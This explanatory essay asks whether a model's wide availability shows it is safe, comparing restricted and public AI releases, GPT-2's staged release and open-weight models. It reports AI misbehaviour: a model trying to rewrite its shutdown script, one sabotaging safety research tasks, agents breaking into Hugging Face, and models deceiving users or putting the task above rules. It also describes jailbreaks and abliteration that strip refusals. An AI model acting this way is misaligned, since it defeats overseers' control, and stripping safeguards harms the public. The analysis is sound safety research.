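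Wide use also exposes faults sooner. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing each system and learning from its use before building the next. It concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". After two years of selling access to GPT-3 and its successors, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. People also found Grok's faults quickly, because anyone could see its pictures.

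Users find a model's faults by running into them, so wide availability is no reason to trust a model on launch day. After a model has been on sale for a year, there is more reason to trust it than a new one, provided that the company has fixed the faults users found.

Developers can sometimes find a model's faults without releasing it widely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

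### The cases side by side

| Model | Who could use it | Why | State of the safeguards | What outsiders confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners at launch | Its hacking ability | Cyber safeguards removed for those partners | UK AISI found that it compromised safety research tasks more often than older versions |
| Claude Fable 5 | Everyone, then nobody for nearly three weeks, then everyone | Anthropic judged the safeguards ready; then a government order, later lifted | Strong but breakable, with one classifier added before its return | The blocks exist, and Amazon got past one of them |
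| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers, then everyone 13 days later | A government request | Unknown for the first customers | Since July, which cyber requests the public version blocks |
| GPT-6 Astra | The public, with a less restricted version for a few testers | Its Critical cyber rating | Standard for most users, relaxed for some vetted ones | The public version refuses advanced cyber requests |
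| Gemini 4 Argon | Partners, then paying users two weeks later | Safety concerns | Looser cyber limits for Fairwind members only | How the paid version responds |
| Grok's image tool | Everyone, with a paid subscription later needed on the public account | Musk held users responsible for misuse | Weak at first, patchy later | Reporters and researchers documented the failures in detail |

Grok alone disproves the rule that a widely available model must be safe. Fable 5 fits the rule better because Anthropic strengthened its safeguards before the launch, but Amazon found a bypass within days. Newer widely available models aren't reliably better protected either. Fable 5.1 was the least robust of the three Claude models in Franco's comparison.

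Restricted access doesn't show that a model is more dangerous, either. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* names Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as two models that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever measured. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) later compared the two with their system-level safeguards off. Mythos Preview scored higher at building exploits (57% to 41%), but GPT-5.5 scored higher on a set of hacking puzzles (71% to 66%). The difference in exploit building may justify some extra caution, but it doesn't make one model dangerous and the other safe.

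A restricted model can also get more scrutiny than a public one. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the UK AISI was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, a restricted model, in October. The institute had missed the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, which has the same parameters as the publicly available Fable 5.1.

Fable 5's withdrawal and return changed its availability far more than its safeguards. Judging safety by availability alone would mean calling the model safe on 11 June, dangerous on 13 June and safe again on 1 July, although Anthropic added just one classifier in that time. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back to some American organisations five days before Fable 5 came back to the public.

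### What else decides who gets a model

Safety is one of several reasons for a company to widen or narrow access:

- **Computing capacity.** Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge for it separately until it had enough capacity. When the model returned in July, subscribers could spend at most half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week. Neither limit had anything to do with hacking or viruses.
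- **Price.** A long attack simulation cost the UK AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. It estimated the same amount of work at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download. A report led by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists cost first among the reasons that American firms adopt such models, ahead of customisation and performance close to the best.
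- **Government orders.** Washington took Fable 5 off the market and limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers it had approved. In China, according to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, a draft rule would ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. It could also restrict the overseas use of any model that officials consider "world-leading", however well its maker has protected it.
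- **Fear of copying.** Every new customer might use the model for distillation. Anthropic gives a safety reason for blocking this, since the copy might have no safeguards. It also has an obvious commercial reason, and outsiders can't tell how much each one counts.
- **Competition.** A company whose rival has just launched a strong model has a reason to hurry. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In this case speed meant more blocking, but another company might hurry by doing less testing.

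Sometimes the developer doesn't decide how widely a model is available. Stability AI initially let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted servers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the parameters 12 days later.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back in 2019

Companies were delaying the release of models long before they had classifiers to finish first. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a small version with 124 million. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's 2019 report on the release, explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August,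 and the full model in November.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academics who worked on language had reacted to OpenAI's caution mostly with hostility, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. (Jeremy Howard also objected to Fable 5's hidden limit seven years later.) VentureBeat reported another complaint, that withholding the model hurt scientists who couldn't afford to rebuild it.

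OpenAI used the nine months to gather evidence, with help from four research organisations. When Cornell researchers asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. It had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

Some of the findings raised concerns about GPT-2's safety. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the model's text, but the company said this wasn't accurate enough to rely on alone.

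GPT-2 had no trained refusals or classifiers, so the full model released in November had no more safeguards than when OpenAI withheld it in February. By then OpenAI had learned more about the risk, and withholding the model had become less useful because others were building their own copies. OpenAI had spoken to more than five such groups by August. The delay therefore kept GPT-2 from people with little money more effectively than from a determined, well-funded organisation.

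People involved in GPT-2's release still disagree about what the delay meant. In 2025 OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" relative to what a model could do. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led the *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal, rejected that account. He replied that releasing the model in steps, and sharing lessons at each one, was fully consistent with the iterative deployment that OpenAI now recommends (Fortune, 2025). If insiders can't agree on whether a restriction reflected a model's danger, outsiders can't infer much about that danger from the restriction alone.

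### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the most available models, because anyone can download them and nobody can take them back. If wide availability showed that a model is safe, open-weight models would be the safest.

Open-weight models are the easiest to inspect. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't need the company's permission and knew exactly which parameters it was testing. But CAISI didn't test Z.ai's online service, and it warns that results there may differ, particularly on safeguards. When a company sells access to an open-weight model through a website, outsiders can't see how that version is deployed.

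CAISI's results depended heavily on how testers asked. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that required it to build exploits step by step and had no openly criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate than the American models, though at a lower rate than other Chinese ones.

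CAISI treats these figures as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because its testers only typed requests. They didn't try abliteration, a technique that finds the pattern in a model's parameters behind its refusals and cancels it. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism scored more than 130 models on how consistently they refused to help a terrorist. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 as released, and about 3 after abliteration.

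Tools for removing a model's safeguards are free, and the process takes minutes for a small model. In September, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories of models advertised as uncensored or free of safeguards. Open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones on the safety test before anyone tampered with them, so a good score at release doesn't show how a model will behave after someone modifies it. The test measures only whether a model provides what the user asks for, not whether the user could carry out an attack with it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of terrorists using the models.

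The two government institutes then jointly tested a stronger model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July and updated in August, reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks. Kimi K3 took over an entire simulated company network in one of ten attempts. It was well behind the best American models in the 41 exploit tasks, where they gained full control of the target program in 20 tasks on average and Kimi K3 did so in none. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot went on to release the parameters, so the public got the model after two governments had reported that its safeguards failed to block offensive work.

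The UK AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers usually just asked again a few times. A more recent comparison suggests an even smaller gap on some tasks. *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, on the-geek.ru, reports that a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks in two network tests by Vals AI, against 81% for an OpenAI model reserved for vetted partners. This second-hand account of two tests is weak evidence, but if it is roughly right, restricting the OpenAI model kept fairly little ability from the public.

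Download counts don't show how strong a model's safeguards are either. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Ding and Anderson cite the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that hackers have since used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

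Open-weight models also have safety benefits. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face needed them to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because Claude's safeguards misclassified Hugging Face's analysis as an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July arguing that open models let more people find and repair flaws.

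Outside testing can also find improvement. The Chinese safety company Fangcun AI found DeepSeek's version 4.1 much safer than earlier versions, though it still sometimes prioritized finishing a task over following the rules. The state newspaper Global Times quotes the firm's chief executive as saying that open-weight models give outsiders more opportunity to examine them this way (*Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*).

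Some developers have started to treat releasing a model for download as a separate safety decision. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Alibaba withheld the parameters of its latest Qwen model. DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December that requires a second approval before anyone can download a model it has approved for its online service. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest models already available. A model could therefore fail that comparison in December and pass it the following summer because rivals had caught up, even if its safeguards had not changed.

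### How far a wide release should move a belief

Availability can still be weak evidence, and a short calculation shows how weak. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that half of all models are well guarded and half are poorly guarded, and that developers widely release 80% of the well-guarded ones and 60% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a widely released model is well guarded is:

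(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 57%

If developers released 40 of 50 well-guarded models and 30 of 50 poorly guarded ones, 40 of the 70 released models would be well guarded. Learning that a model had been released would then raise the probability that it is well guarded from 50% to only about 57%.

The result depends on how often poorly guarded models reach the public:

| Poorly guarded models released widely (invented) | Chance that a widely released model is well guarded | Chance that a held-back model is well guarded |
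|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 30% | 73% | 22% |
| 10% | 89% | 18% |

If developers are as likely to release a poorly guarded model as a well-guarded one, availability is no evidence of safety. It is strong evidence only if they rarely release a poorly guarded model, as in the bottom row. Nobody has measured the real rates, but Grok and Kimi K3 are reasons to doubt that developers release poorly guarded models so rarely.

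With the original 80% and 60%, holding a model back is stronger evidence than releasing it, because it happens less often. This no longer applies once the reason for holding it back is known. For example, if a government holds back every new model for a month, the delay is not evidence about the safety of any particular one.

A decent test is much stronger evidence than wide availability. If well-guarded models pass it 90% of the time and poorly guarded ones 20% of the time (also invented figures), a pass raises the probability that a model is well guarded from the same 50% to 82%.

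### Why a vetted tier can carry less total risk

A version with fewer safeguards is more dangerous in the hands of any one attacker. Total risk also depends on how many attackers have it. A rough formula for misuse is:

expected harm = users × share who are malicious × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose that one user in 100,000 is malicious and tries once. These numbers are invented too:

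| | Public version | Vetted tier |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious users | 100 | 0.1 |
| Attempts that succeed | 1% | 100%, because there are no safeguards |
| Expected successes | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected successes per million users | 0.1 | 10 |

An average of 0.1 means one success for every ten programmes of this size. The public version's safeguards stop 99% of attempts, but it still leads to ten times as many successes because it has a thousand times as many users. Per user, the vetted tier is a hundred times as risky. So people who call Mythos 5 more dangerous than Fable 5 and people who think Fable 5 carries more total risk could both be right.

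The example assumes the same share of malicious users in both groups, so it ignores any effect of vetting. Good vetting should lower that share in the vetted tier, but attackers have more reason to seek out an account without safeguards. If one vetted user in 1,000 were malicious, the vetted tier would produce ten successes and be the riskier of the two.

If each of the 100 attackers made 100 independent attempts on the public version, about 63 of them would get through at least once, unless monitoring caught them first. The harm from each success may also differ. A jailbreak of the public version may yield only part of an attack, while a malicious vetted user can use all of the model's capabilities. If that made each success by a vetted user ten times as harmful, the two versions in the table would carry equal risk.

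### What two versions of one model share

The calculation covers people who set out to misuse a model, but not harmful things a model does on its own, such as attacking a system outside its task. That tendency comes from the parameters, which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share, so Anthropic expected Fable 5 to behave similarly to Mythos 5, which it tested for misaligned behaviour such as deceiving the user. A customer who chooses the public version to get a better-behaved model is therefore probably mistaken.

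Safeguards around the model can still stop some harm. A classifier that blocks exploits may catch one that the model writes without being asked. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* cites a test by the research organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. It tried this in 40% of runs without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. However, someone who downloads the model's parameters doesn't get those filters.

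Wider release gives a harmful tendency more chances to show. If a model did something harmful once in a million sessions, ten million sessions would produce about ten incidents on average, and 10,000 sessions would produce 0.01. Restricting access reduces the number of incidents without improving the model's behavior. It also doesn't prevent incidents during a company's internal use. OpenAI's agents were running internally when they broke into Hugging Face.

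### Better indicators

Other evidence bears more directly on safety, but outsiders can see only some of it:

| Indicator | What it helps to judge | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the live service blocks a request that the company says it blocks | Whether the restriction exists | Any customer, if the test is legal and allowed |
| Expert hours needed for a universal jailbreak, with the version, subject and date | How hard the safeguards are to defeat | Government institutes and testing firms; the public, if they name the model |
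| Time from a reported bypass to a repair that works | How well the company maintains its safeguards | The company and whoever reported the bypass |
| Successful misuse per million sessions | Total harm from misuse | The company, or an evaluator with its logs |
| Share of vetted accounts that met the published rules | Whether vetting works | An auditor who can read the applications |
| How often the model acts outside its instructions, with and without filters | The tendency that all versions share, and how much the filters help | Testers with both versions; anyone with enough computing power, for the unfiltered half of the test on an open-weight model |
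| What an open-weight model will do after someone removes its refusals | The risk once people have downloaded it | Anyone with the skill and the computers |

Most people would have to rent servers to test the largest models. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each.

The rate of successful misuse per million sessions is the measure closest to what the public wants to know, but it is among the hardest to observe. Even the company can count only the misuse it detects, so a low rate could mean strong safeguards or weak monitoring. An evaluator could help tell these apart by planting, say, 100 harmful test sessions in the traffic and counting how many the monitoring detects. If it detected 80, the true number of similar attacks would be about a quarter higher than the company's count.
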